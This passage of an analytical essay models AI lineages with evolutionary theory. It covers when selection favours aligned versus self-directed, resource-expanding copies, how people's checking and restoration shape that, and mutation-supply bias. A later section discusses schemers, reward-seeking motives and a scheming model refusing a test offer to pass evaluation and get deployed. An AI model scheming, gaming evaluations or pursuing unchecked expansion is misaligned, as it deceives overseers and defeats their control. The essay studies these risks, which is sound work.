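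In a normal cycle, a self-directed copy leaves m copies and an aligned one leaves m(1 − c). But each cycle has probability p of a shock that hits the whole lineage at once, such as a fault in the shared weights, a loss of power or a coordinated shutdown. The autonomous restoration capacity, h_A, is the number of copies the lineage can then restore by its own means for each copy it had. The human restoration capacity, h_H, is the number people can add for each copy they choose to help.

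People try to help the copies that have helped them. They help an aligned copy with probability s, the *targeting accuracy*, and a self-directed copy with probability 1 − s. The difference between the two probabilities is r = 2s − 1, which is 0 if people help at random and 1 if they never make a mistake. In normal cycles, people may also reward copies with the same accuracy. Each reward is enough for mB more copies.

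| Average number of copies left by | Shock (probability p) | Normal cycle (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| An aligned copy | s × h_H + h_A | m(1 − c + sB) |
| A self-directed copy | (1 − s) × h_H + h_A | m(1 + (1 − s)B) |

### Why selection favours a hedge

A lineage's size after many cycles is its starting size multiplied by its growth factor in each cycle. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so in the long run the lineage with the highest expected logarithm of its growth factor outnumbers the others. Thomas Brennan and Lo built a general theory of behaviour on this principle in 2011.

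In a simple example from *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026), the environment rewards completing a task in 80% of generations and obeying a rule of conduct in the other 20%. All copies in a generation face the same rule, and those that choose the unrewarded action leave no descendants. An individual copy does best by always choosing the task, since this succeeds 80% of the time. But if every copy does so, the lineage dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct. The fastest-growing lineage sends 80% of its copies to the task and 20% to conduct, although each copy then succeeds only 68% of the time.

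This is the same rule the accurate trader followed by dividing bets in proportion to the true probabilities. Departing from it lowers the lineage's growth rate by the relative entropy, the same quantity that measured a trader's belief error. A lineage that sent 95% of its copies to the task would fall behind the best one by about 13% per generation.

The hedge is valuable because all the copies share the same risk. If the rewarded action varied independently from copy to copy, some copies would always succeed, and a lineage would grow fastest by always choosing the task.

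The same reasoning applies to restoration after a shock. In this invented example, a lineage grows by half in a normal cycle if all its copies are self-directed (m = 1.5). Each cycle has a 5% chance of a shock, alignment uses a fifth of a copy's resources, people target their help with 95% accuracy, and there are no rewards. Each copy that people help after a shock leaves one copy (h_H = 1). The table shows how large a lineage of size 1 becomes after 20 cycles, including one with a shock.

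| Share of copies aligned | Growth factor in a normal cycle | Size if it can't restore itself | Size if its own capacity is a fifth of people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.50 | 111 | 554 |
| 20% | 1.44 | 235 | 439 |
| All | 1.20 | 30 | 37 |

If the lineages cannot restore themselves, the self-directed one keeps only 5% of its copies after the shock, while the one with 20% alignment keeps 23%. The partly aligned lineage ends up about twice as large, even though its average growth factor per cycle is lower (1.38 against 1.43). If the lineages can restore themselves to some extent, the self-directed one ends up larger.

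### Hedge, leakage and substitution

The best share of aligned copies follows from a short calculation. Without rewards, a lineage's expected log growth is

p × log[(1 − s)h_H + h_A + f × r × h_H] + (1 − p) × log[m(1 − fc)]

More alignment raises the first term and lowers the second. At the best value of f, a little more alignment gains exactly as much in shocks as it loses in normal cycles, so

p ÷ (k + f) = (1 − p)c ÷ (1 − fc)

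Here k is [(1 − s) + h_A/h_H] ÷ r. It compares the restoration that a self-directed copy gets anyway with the extra restoration that a copy earns by being aligned. Solving for f gives p/c − (1 − p)k, or, written out in full,

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/r

If the result is negative, the best share is zero, and if it is above one, the best share is one. Lo and Zhao disclose that they used AI systems to derive several of their mathematical results, but readers can check this one by hand.

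The first term, p/c, is the *hedge*. A lineage with no other protection should spend a fraction p of its resources on alignment, like an insurance premium. If the risk p is 5% and each aligned copy spends a fifth of its resources (c), a quarter of the copies have to be aligned. The next term, *leakage*, reduces that share because people sometimes restore self-directed copies by mistake. The last term, *substitution*, reduces it further because the lineage can partly restore itself.

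With the same numbers as before, the terms are:

| Autonomous capacity relative to human capacity | Hedge | Leakage | Substitution | Best share of aligned copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0 |

Alignment disappears once the lineage's capacity to restore itself reaches about 19% of people's capacity to restore it. If people never made mistakes, this threshold would be about 26%. Even if the lineage can't restore itself at all, selection favours any alignment only if people target their help with an accuracy above about 83%.

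If s is 0.5, people help both kinds of copy equally often and only the aligned ones give anything up, so the best share is always zero, even if the service helps people a great deal. A larger or healthier human population might support more AI, but every lineage would benefit, including those that contributed nothing.

Rewards in normal cycles can have the opposite effect. If rB is at least c, an aligned copy does no worse than a self-directed one in normal cycles and better in shocks, so selection favours full alignment. In the example, the reward must be at least 22% of normal growth for this to hold. A smaller reward can be enough when combined with the hedge, whose formula becomes p[1 + (1 − s)B] ÷ (c − rB). With no autonomous capacity, a reward of about 17% makes full alignment the best choice.

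The condition resembles Hamilton's rule in biology, under which animals evolve to help relatives if the benefit to the relative, multiplied by their relatedness, exceeds the helper's loss. Hendrycks doubts that kin selection will protect people from AIs, but in this model accurate targeting takes the place of relatedness. When rewards are large, the situation is close to domestication, because people's choices make helpful AIs multiply fastest.

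However, a lineage can outcompete the fully self-directed one without being restrained. In the example, the lineage with 20% alignment still spends 96% of its resources on making copies, and even a fully aligned lineage spends 80%. No lineage in the model chooses to stop growing. As in most of the experiments with microbes, the competitors are all expansionist, and they differ in how much growth they give up for protection.

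### Lineages that learn to repair themselves

The model so far treats a lineage's autonomous capacity as fixed. Lo and Zhao also let lineages invest resources to increase it. Alignment and investment then provide the same protection, and selection favours whichever provides more restoration for the same amount given up by the lineage.

Each unit of resources that a lineage spends on alignment yields rh_H/c units of restoration, which in the example is 4.5 times the human capacity h_H. If investment yields less than this, the lineage invests nothing and 20% of its copies help people. If it yields even slightly more, alignment falls to zero. The lineage still spends about 4% of its resources on protection, but none of this goes to people.

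So a small technical improvement could end a long period of helpful behaviour, and people could not predict the change from that behaviour. The change is abrupt in the model because it treats the two kinds of protection as perfect substitutes. Real failures vary. A lineage that could reload its own software might still need people to replace burnt-out hardware, so it could have reason to keep some alignment while investing in its own repairs.

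Dependence can also weaken without technical progress. Suppose people can restore only a fixed total number of copies after each shock. As the AI population grows, the human capacity per copy shrinks, while each copy's autonomous capacity stays the same. If autonomous capacity starts at a tenth of human capacity per copy, doubling the population raises that ratio to a fifth, and the best share of aligned copies falls from 9% to zero.

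Shocks may reduce the population and bring alignment back for a time. But if a self-directed lineage can grow in the long run without human help, its population eventually stays too large for alignment to return. Such growth requires p log h_A + (1 − p) log m to be positive.

Whether help gets diluted in this way depends on the kind of repair. Engineers who replace processors can serve only a limited number of machines, but a software patch can repair a million copies as easily as one. Lo and Zhao assume repair by patching elsewhere in the paper. Patches may well be the more common kind of repair for copies that share weights.

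### People who stop checking

Targeting help accurately takes effort because people have to find out which systems have been helpful. The benefits may also reach people who make no such effort. The model therefore includes both people who check before helping and people who help at random.

Suppose the people who check are right 95% of the time. In the example, average accuracy must exceed 83% for any alignment to be advantageous, even if AIs can't restore themselves, so at least 73% of people must check. Below that level, checking has no benefit because too few people do it to change how AIs behave.

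If everyone benefits equally from alignment, people who check always do worse than those who don't, so both checking and alignment gradually disappear. If those who check keep part of the benefit for themselves, the outcome depends on how many people check at the start. Above a critical number, checking produces more alignment, which makes checking more worthwhile, until everyone checks. If fewer people check at the start, the practice may die out before it becomes worthwhile.

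Free riding is a real problem, but the model seems to overstate it by treating checking as a trait that people inherit and that spreads through differences in human population growth. A cloud provider or an insurer could check on behalf of millions of customers and charge them for it. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that institutions could change this result. Relying on a few large institutions would create other problems, since their mistakes would affect every lineage at once, but it wouldn't require 73% of the public to take part.

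### Some alignment and enough alignment

Even if selection favours some alignment, it may not be enough for people to survive. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned activity raises human population growth, that self-directed activity lowers it, and that both effects get stronger as AIs become more numerous relative to people. If there is no limit to how strong they get, the share of aligned copies that people need is

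harm ÷ (benefit + harm)

where each term is the effect of the same amount of AI activity. If a self-directed copy does as much harm as an aligned copy does good, people need half of all copies to be aligned. The 20% in the example is enough only if aligned activity does people at least four times as much good as self-directed activity does harm.

In the model, when AIs can outgrow people without human help, even a share just below the required level leads to human extinction. Alignment that falls slightly short can still look reassuring for a long time, because AIs have little effect on people while they are relatively rare.

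When AIs can't restore themselves at all, they can't drive the human population to zero, even if they help people too little. In one simulation, selection favours an aligned share of 20%, but people need 32%. The human population falls, so people can restore fewer AI copies after each shock, and the AI population collapses. The human population then recovers, and the cycle starts again.

In between, chance can decide the outcome. Lo and Zhao simulated AIs with some capacity to restore themselves, and assumed that a larger human population can restore more copies. If people multiply quickly enough early on, their help becomes valuable enough for selection to favour the alignment they need. If AIs multiply faster, people start to decline before that point, and their help becomes even less valuable. With identical starting conditions, people reached that point within ten human generations in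 52% of 1,000 random sequences of shocks. More early disasters for AI gave people more time. The first human generation had five shocks in one run where people succeeded, compared with a single shock in one where they failed.

These results depend heavily on assumed effects on human numbers. Lo and Zhao specify the benefit and the harm directly instead of deriving them from an account of work, food or conflict. The general point that selection could favour some alignment without favouring enough seems sound, because the share that is best for an AI lineage doesn't have to match the share that people need. Lo and Zhao also find that direct control over which AIs get copied can favour alignment but doesn't guarantee that it will emerge or last.

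### Copies that act together

The hedge works only if a lineage's copies behave differently from one another. The main model assumes that each copy chooses independently, so a lineage with a 20% chance of alignment per copy always has about 20% of its copies helping people. But copies of an AI model share weights, so they may well make the same choice in the same situation.

An appendix to the paper examines the opposite extreme, in which all copies of a lineage take the same action in each cycle. A lineage then can't spread its risk, and selection favours either full alignment or full self-direction. In the example, full self-direction wins even if AIs can't restore themselves at all. The table of three lineages suggests this result, since the fully aligned lineage reached a size of 30 and the self-directed one reached 111. If alignment used up a tenth of a copy's resources instead of a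 fifth, full alignment would win as long as the lineage's own capacity was below about 9% of people's.

Real systems probably fall between the two extremes, since copies of one model work for different users with different instructions. Where they fall could matter as much as any number in the formula. Researchers could test where they fall by giving many copies the same opportunity to help at some disadvantage to themselves.

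The best share also depends on the length of a cycle. A 5% chance of a shock in six months is about a 2.5% chance in three. If developers moved to three-month cycles and aligned copies still gave up a fifth of their resources in each one, the best share in the example would fall from 20% to about 7%, because the lineage would lose those resources twice as often while facing the same danger per year. Lo and Zhao note that the hedge term depends on how one defines a cycle, so even a careful measurement of p would be hard to use without an equally careful measurement of c.

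Selection may also be too slow to reach the share that the formula predicts. In simulated populations that started mostly aligned, the median time to come close to that share ranged from 600 to 2,200 cycles. At 50 cycles per human generation, that is roughly 12 to 45 generations, and the technology would surely change before then. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) shows that selection alone can take arbitrarily long if the best type starts rare, and that agents that learn and pass on what they learn avoid this delay. Agents that also search among variants of themselves can adapt faster still, but if they judge those variants by the wrong standard, more searching leads them to the wrong behaviour sooner.

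### When the environment rewards only the task

*Alignment by Socialization* applies the same theory of growth to a different trait, the choice between finishing a task and obeying a rule of conduct. A lineage that always chooses the task outgrows every other in a test environment where an automatic scorer rewards only finished tasks. But if the environment sometimes rewards conduct instead, that lineage dies out the first time this happens, after an average of 1.6 generations in the paper's numerical example.

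The set of possible policies is the same in both environments, so we can't predict which policy will win by counting them. Brennan and colleagues also study agents that adjust to what their environment has rewarded. When people supply the rewards, these agents learn people's trade-offs, but later training that rewards only the task can undo this learning. Brennan and colleagues add that agents can learn bad behaviour as effectively as good behaviour if their environment is badly designed.

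The comparison with resource hunger is loose, because an agent that always finishes its task doesn't have to acquire anything for itself. The penalty is also extreme, since developers don't usually delete every copy of a model when one breaks a rule. If unrewarded copies left some descendants, a lineage that always chose the task might survive. The model of restoration is more realistic here, because it lets a self-directed lineage recover after a shock if people help it by mistake or it can help itself.

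### How large the winning regions are

In the model of restoration, full self-direction wins exactly when leakage and substitution cancel out the hedge. To see how often selection favours alignment, Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of parameters. Their baseline ranges put the probability of a shock between 0.1% and 5% and the cost of alignment between 2% and 50%, and they left out rewards and autonomous capacity. Selection favoured some alignment in 7.9% of the combinations and enough for people to survive in 2.4%, so full self-direction won in about 92%.

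They then repeated the exercise with more frequent shocks, more accurate targeting, a smaller penalty for alignment and a lower required share. Selection favoured enough alignment in 99.7% of the combinations, and full self-direction won in almost none.

Reading the 92% as the probability that self-directed AIs will win would be a counting argument that counts parameter values instead of goals. It would also face the problem of the random chord. When Lo and Zhao spread their draws evenly over the probability of a shock and the cost of alignment, instead of over the logarithms of these numbers, the 2.4% fell to 1.5%. Adding a reward of 20% of normal growth had a far larger effect, raising the figure to 36.4%. Without rewards, giving lineages an autonomous capacity equal to a tenth of people's capacity cut the proportion of combinations with any alignment from 7.9% to about 5%.

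*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* warns against treating these fractions as probabilities, and describes its thresholds as "theoretical conditions rather than quantitative forecasts". The size of the region in which self-direction wins is no evidence about whether actual AI lineages are in it. Its authors chose the parameters for illustration and know of no record of the kind of shared failure that p describes. To learn whether self-directed lineages are fitter today, someone would have to find out how often such failures happen, who repairs the damage, and whether helpful systems get repaired first.

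## When the number of variants does matter

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds, so a chain of 100 can take 20¹⁰⁰ forms, or about 10¹³⁰. The creationist calculation uses this number but leaves out all the steps between a useless protein and a working one, which Gyges compares to claiming that nobody can live a mile away because nobody has legs a mile long.

Suppose, for simplicity, that only one chain of 100 amino acids is perfect, but that each correct amino acid makes the protein work slightly better. Drawing whole chains at random would take about 10¹³⁰ attempts. Making random changes to one amino acid at a time and keeping every improvement would take about 10,000.

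Real proteins are more complicated, since many different chains work and some improvements require several changes at once. But the example also shows when the creationists' count would be right. If a partly correct chain worked no better than a useless one, selection would have nothing to act on and the search would be hopeless. Selection can only favour variants that already exist, and how soon a variant arises depends on the process that produces new ones.

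### Many sequences for one shape

An organism's *genotype* is its hereditary information, and its *phenotype* is the set of traits that result from it. Mutations change the genotype, but selection acts on the phenotype. Many genotypes can produce the same phenotype, so some phenotypes may arise far more often than others even if every mutation is equally likely.

RNA is a convenient example because a computer can predict how a short molecule folds. A molecule made of 20 units, with four possible kinds of unit, has about 1.1 trillion possible sequences, but these fold into only 11,219 shapes. According to *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace*, about ten billion times as many sequences fold into the most common shape as into the rarest.

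Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The Arrival of the Frequent*, worked out how long a population with one shape takes to discover another. If the population is diverse, the median wait in generations is

0.69 ÷ (mutations per generation × probability that a mutation produces the new shape)

With one mutation per generation, a shape produced by one in a thousand mutations takes about 690 generations to appear, and a shape produced by one in a billion takes about 690 million. In a uniform population, the wait is calculated differently but is still inversely proportional to the probability of producing the shape.

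In simulations with the 20-unit molecules, populations found the most accessible shapes in about 1,000 generations. After two billion generations, over 42% of the shapes that a single mutation could produce had still not appeared. Schaper and Louis estimate that finding all of them would take more than ten trillion generations. Nearly a quarter of all shapes could not be reached from the starting shape by a single mutation, and a few of these were common in the space as a whole. So the total number of sequences for a shape is only a rough guide to how soon it will appear. The number of those sequences that are one mutation away from the population's current sequences matters more.

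Schaper and Louis then had two shapes compete to replace a less fit third in a simulated population of 1,000 molecules, each 12 units long. About 6.7% of mutations produced the common alternative and 0.15% produced the rare one, a ratio of about 45 to one. They set the common shape's fitness advantage at 0.2% and varied the rare one's from 0.2% upwards. The common shape was much more likely to take over, even when the rare one was much fitter, because it appeared earlier and more often. They call this the "arrival of the frequent".

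These were simulations, but natural RNA shows a similar pattern. *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace* reports that drawing sequences at random predicts well how often each shape occurs in nature, even though the method ignores selection. Drawing shapes at random, with an equal chance for each, gives very different results. Both methods rely on counting, but only the count of sequences reflects how new shapes arise, because mutations change sequences.

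### Simple forms arise more often

Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022) found in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* that the phenotypes produced by the most genotypes tend to be simple. In one of their models, a genome describes a set of square tiles and which edges stick together, and the tiles assemble into a shape. The researchers gave the highest fitness to shapes made of 16 tiles. There are 13,079,255 of these, all equally fit.

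The 17 most symmetrical shapes made up about 30% of the outcomes. If every shape had been equally likely, these 17 would have made up about one in 770,000. Counting possible shapes would have led us to expect asymmetry, much as counting possible functions led people to expect overfitting.

Johnston and colleagues explain this with the analogy of a monkey at a typewriter. A monkey is extremely unlikely to type "01" 500 times in a row, because that takes 1,000 correct keystrokes. But if a computer runs whatever the monkey types as a program, 21 correct keystrokes are enough for a program that prints "01" 500 times. Similarly, a symmetrical shape needs fewer instructions because it can use the same tile in several places. The rest of the genome can vary without changing the shape, so more genomes produce it.

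The same bias appears in natural RNA. Molecules of 30 units have about three million possible shapes. Only 17,603 of these appear in the database the researchers used, and they tend to be simple. A shape's frequency in the database has a correlation of 0.71 with its frequency among random sequences.

Simple forms do not always prevail. Johnston and colleagues note that the bias toward simplicity may be weak for traits that depend on many genes. In *Reply to Ocklenburg and Mundorf* (2022), they agree that asymmetry can be useful, as it may be in brains. They predict that simple forms will tend to appear earlier in evolution, and rarer, better-adapted forms later.

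### The chance of surviving while rare

Even a fitter variant can disappear by bad luck while it has only a few copies. Suppose that each copy of a new variant leaves 1 + a copies on average, while its rivals leave one, and that the number varies at random from copy to copy. Let q be the probability that a line starting from a single copy survives. The line dies out only if the lines of all its offspring die out. If the number of offspring follows the Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent chance events, this gives

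1 − q = e^(−(1 + a)q)

For small a, the solution is approximately q = 2a, so a variant with a 1% advantage disappears about 98% of the time. R. A. Fisher began this analysis in 1922, and the result is now called Haldane's formula. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* gives a more general version, in which the probability of survival is 2a divided by the variance in the number of offspring.

The rule assumes a constant population size. *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context* finds that a variant is less likely to be lost early if even one carrier can greatly enlarge the whole population within a generation. An AI variant that quickly obtained a lot of new hardware might have this advantage, provided its own copies got to use it.

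Successful variants of a given kind thus appear at a rate proportional to

supply × advantage

where supply is how often the kind arises. If one kind arises 10,000 times less often than another but has ten times the advantage, the commoner kind produces 1,000 successful variants for every one of the rarer kind. It establishes itself first about 99.9% of the time. To have an even chance of being first, the rarer kind would need 10,000 times the advantage, which is impossible under this rule if the commoner kind has an advantage of even 1%, since no probability can exceed one.

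### When being first is enough

Whether the first variant to establish itself wins depends partly on how common useful mutations are. *Mutational Biases Influence Parallel Adaptation* describes a "first come, first served" pattern when they are rare, in which one can take over before the next appears. When they are common, many spread at the same time and the fittest will probably win, regardless of which mutations arise most often.

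Suppose that in a population of a million, the more common kind of variant arises once per generation and has a 1% advantage, while the rarer kind arises once every 10,000 generations and has a 10% advantage. The more common kind will establish itself after about 50 generations on average and take over in about another 1,400. The rarer kind will probably not have appeared by then. But it is still about 9% fitter than the more common kind, so if it keeps arising, it should eventually establish itself, after roughly 60,000 generations on average, and then take over.

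If the population were 10,000 times larger, 10,000 variants of the more common kind and one of the rarer kind would arise in every generation. On average, the rarer kind would outnumber the more common one after about 130 generations, when the two together would still make up less than a thousandth of the population. The two kinds arise in the same ratio as in the smaller population, but in the larger one that ratio hardly matters.

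Both situations probably occur among AI systems. Only a few companies train the largest models from scratch, so a kind of model that training rarely produces might not appear for a long time. But users and software agents can try enormous numbers of prompts and configurations, so a rare but much fitter variant is more likely to appear among them before others have taken over.

A wait of 60,000 generations is about seven years for prompts that agents copy every hour. For model families that developers replace every six months, it is 30,000 years, so the rarer kind's eventual win doesn't matter in practice.

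A common variant's early success can also keep a fitter one out permanently. In the experiment with two competing RNA shapes, no single mutation led from the common shape to the rare one, so once the common shape had taken over, the population could reach the rare one only through several mutations, some of them possibly harmful. The environment may also change before a rare variant arrives, so that the variant is no longer the fittest. *Mutational hotspots lead to robust but suboptimal adaptive outcomes in certain environments* describes a related problem. A part of the genome that mutates very often can provide a quick solution, but this may hide slower routes to a better one.

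Among AI systems, an incumbent could also gain fitness from being common. If most customers' software works only with the incumbent, and this raises its growth by 15%, a newcomer that is otherwise 9% fitter will lose share each time it appears. An expansionist variant might be shut out this way, or it might equally shut out fitter variants by acquiring most of the available hardware before they arise.

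### Slower but harder to break

The number of working variants can also affect fitness. If most mutations are harmful, a type that copies itself quickly may produce many broken offspring, while a slower type with more working neighbours produces fewer.

Wilke and Adami (2003), in *Evolution of mutational robustness*, express this as a rule. When mutations are either harmless or fatal, a strain's growth rate is the speed at which it copies itself multiplied by the share of its offspring that survive. In an example based on theirs, strain A copies itself 1.5 times as fast as strain B, but only 10% of its mutated offspring survive, compared with 20% of B's. If half of all offspring carry a mutation, A's growth rate is 1.5 × 0.55, or about 0.83, and B's is 0.60. If all offspring do, A's rate falls to 0.15 and B's to 0.20. B wins only when more than about 91% of offspring carry a mutation.

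Wilke, Adami and colleagues tested the idea with self-copying computer programs that competed for processor time, as Ray's programs did in Tierra. They let each of 40 strains evolve for 1,000 generations in two environments, one with four times the mutation rate of the other but otherwise identical. They then chose 12 pairs in which the program from the low-mutation environment copied itself at least 50% faster than its counterpart. In two of the pairs, it was more than ten times faster. In all 12 pairs, the faster program won when the two competed at low mutation rates, and the slower one won at high rates.

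The researchers called this "survival of the flattest" because the slower programs occupied lower but broader peaks on the fitness landscape. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* calls the name misleading because it suggests that the fittest lost. If fitness includes robustness to mutation, the slower programs were the fittest when mutations were frequent. This seems right, and it means the experiment shows that copying speed is a poor measure of fitness when copies often change, which doesn't contradict the share rule. Wilke and Adami also acknowledge that virologists had found no clear experimental case of a slower virus displacing a faster one in this way.

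In a press release on the experiment, Caltech concluded that unselfish genes may outcompete selfish ones when mutation rates are high. "Selfish" is a metaphor here, since none of the programs gave anything up for others. The result is not evidence that restrained AI systems will win.

Computers copy AI models almost perfectly, so random mutation is not much of a threat to them. But people often modify models after copying them, for instance by training them further on their own data. Suppose an expansionist variant multiplies 20% faster than the rest, but each modification has a 30% chance of removing its expansionist disposition. If people modify more than about 56% of copies in each generation, the disposition becomes less common despite its advantage, assuming that modifications never create it. Modification could also remove restraint, so whether it helps or hinders expansionists depends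 on which disposition survives it better.

### Ties

When several variants are equally fit, selection does not favor any of them, so which one becomes common depends on supply, and on chance if the population is small. *Distribution of mutation rates challenges evolutionary predictability* describes this as the case where supply is obviously important. Even then, measuring supply requires counting the right things.

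Cells specify each amino acid by three DNA letters, for example ATG for methionine. *Mutation bias and the predictability of evolution* explains that one single-letter change to ATG gives a code for valine, two others give leucine, and three others give isoleucine. If all three replacements were equally useful, we might expect valine a sixth of the time, leucine a third and isoleucine half. If we counted amino acids instead of changes, we would expect each a third of the time.

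The changes are not equally likely either. Biologists call a swap between A and G, or between C and T, a *transition*, and any other swap a *transversion*. If all swaps were equally likely, a third of them would be transitions. Sane, Parveen and Agashe (2025), in *Mutation bias alters the distribution of fitness effects of mutations*, report that transitions make up about 54% of these swaps in the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. They also engineered strains whose swaps ranged from 97% transitions to 98% transversions. The table applies these figures to the example, treating all transitions as equally likely, and likewise all transversions.

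| Mutation process | Valine | Leucine | Isoleucine |
|---|---|---|---|
| All changes equally likely | 17% | 33% | 50% |
| Ordinary *E. coli* (54% transitions) | 27% | 23% | 50% |
| Strain with 97% transitions | 48.5% | 1.5% | 50% |
| Strain with 98% transversions | 1% | 49% | 50% |

Leucine has twice as many routes as valine in every row, but it is the less likely outcome in two of the four. A count of routes is evidence only if we know how often the process takes each one.

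Strategy-stealing would produce ties between AI systems with different goals. A count of goals would then be relevant to what the winners ultimately want, provided it reflected how often developers and training actually produce each goal.

### Motives that earn the same reward

AI training can produce such ties. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025), Mallen and Shlegeris consider a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from another model.

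In this simple model, three kinds of motive can be maximally fit. The first is scheming. The second belongs to a *fitness-seeker*, which wants reward itself or something closely tied to being selected. The third is a patchwork of narrower drives, such as wanting to pass tests in one setting and to please the scoring model in another, which together produce the highest-scoring behaviour everywhere in training. The motive developers intended is usually less fit, because flawed tests sometimes reward behaviour they did not want.

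Reward alone doesn't separate these three, so the prediction depends on the implicit priors. Simplicity might favour fitness-seeking and scheming, since one general motive can replace many special rules. Speed might favour narrow drives over both, and fitness-seekers over schemers, since schemers have to work out why being selected serves their goals. The counting argument is supposed to favour scheming. These considerations conflict, so the outcome depends on how strong each is.

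The post also describes something like the arrival of the frequent. Many current models probably finish training without trying some of the cheats that would have earned them more reward. Training can't reinforce behaviour that never occurs, so these models stay closer to what they learned from imitating text.

Ties can also break when the environment changes. Developers might credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful, to see whether it accepts. A model that wants only reward would take the offer and reveal itself, while a capable schemer would refuse in order to be deployed. If developers then discarded the models that accepted, schemers would become fitter than reward-seekers, and the initial ratio between the two would matter less.

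The commenter seems right to object to using counts as priors without evidence about the biases of neural networks. Suppose there are a million possible scheming goals and only one way to be a fitness-seeker. If goals arose independently and equally often, nearly all models would be schemers. But suppose training is biased, so that it gives a model a long-term goal of any kind in only one run in 50 and makes it a fitness-seeker in the other 49. Then 2% of models are schemers, and another million possible goals would only divide that 2% more finely.

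Johnston and colleagues cite some evidence about these biases. In the studies they cite, neural networks with randomly chosen weights strongly favoured simple outputs, and SGD found these outputs about as often as random sampling did. For such networks, counting weight settings is much better than counting functions, because it roughly matches what training produces. But we still couldn't use it to estimate how common scheming is without a way to recognise which settings produce scheming. Simplicity is also hard to apply to motives, since a goal that takes few words to describe may require complicated machinery in a network.

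### Measuring supply in AI systems

A count of AI variants is evidence about which ones will arise when each variant is weighted by how likely it is to be produced. The processes that produce expansionist variants include initial training, later modification and prompt writing. Someone would have to measure how often each of these produces a disposition to acquire and reinvest resources, before customers or developers select among the results.

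Researchers could train many models with the same method but different random starting points, then give each one opportunities to gain resources its task doesn't require. They would have to include the failures that developers normally throw away, because a survey of released models couldn't separate the supply of variants from developers' selection among them. Pilgrim and colleagues' neutral condition does something similar for prompts. It shows what rewording produces when nobody rewards the results.

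Detecting rare dispositions would require many trials. If one training run in a thousand produced an expansionist model, researchers would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. That may be feasible for small models, light modifications and prompts, but not for the largest models. Researchers would then have to test whether results from small models carry over to large ones.

Besides supply, a forecast would require knowing each kind's advantage in the environment where it competes and how unevenly copies spread. If, for example, one prompt in a hundred were copied 100 times and the others never, the variance in the number of copies would be about 99. The general version of Haldane's formula would then give a prompt with a 10% advantage about a 0.2% chance of lasting success, compared with nearly 20% under the simple rule. Copying this uneven would make successful variants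 much rarer, so the first one would be more likely to win before a fitter one gets started.

Measurements of supply could also go out of date. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* reports that when biologists changed the mutation bias of *E. coli*, strains that favoured previously rare types of mutation gained access to more beneficial mutations, while strains that exaggerated the usual bias had access to up to ten times fewer. A new training method could similarly make a once-rare kind of AI common, even if its fitness had not changed.
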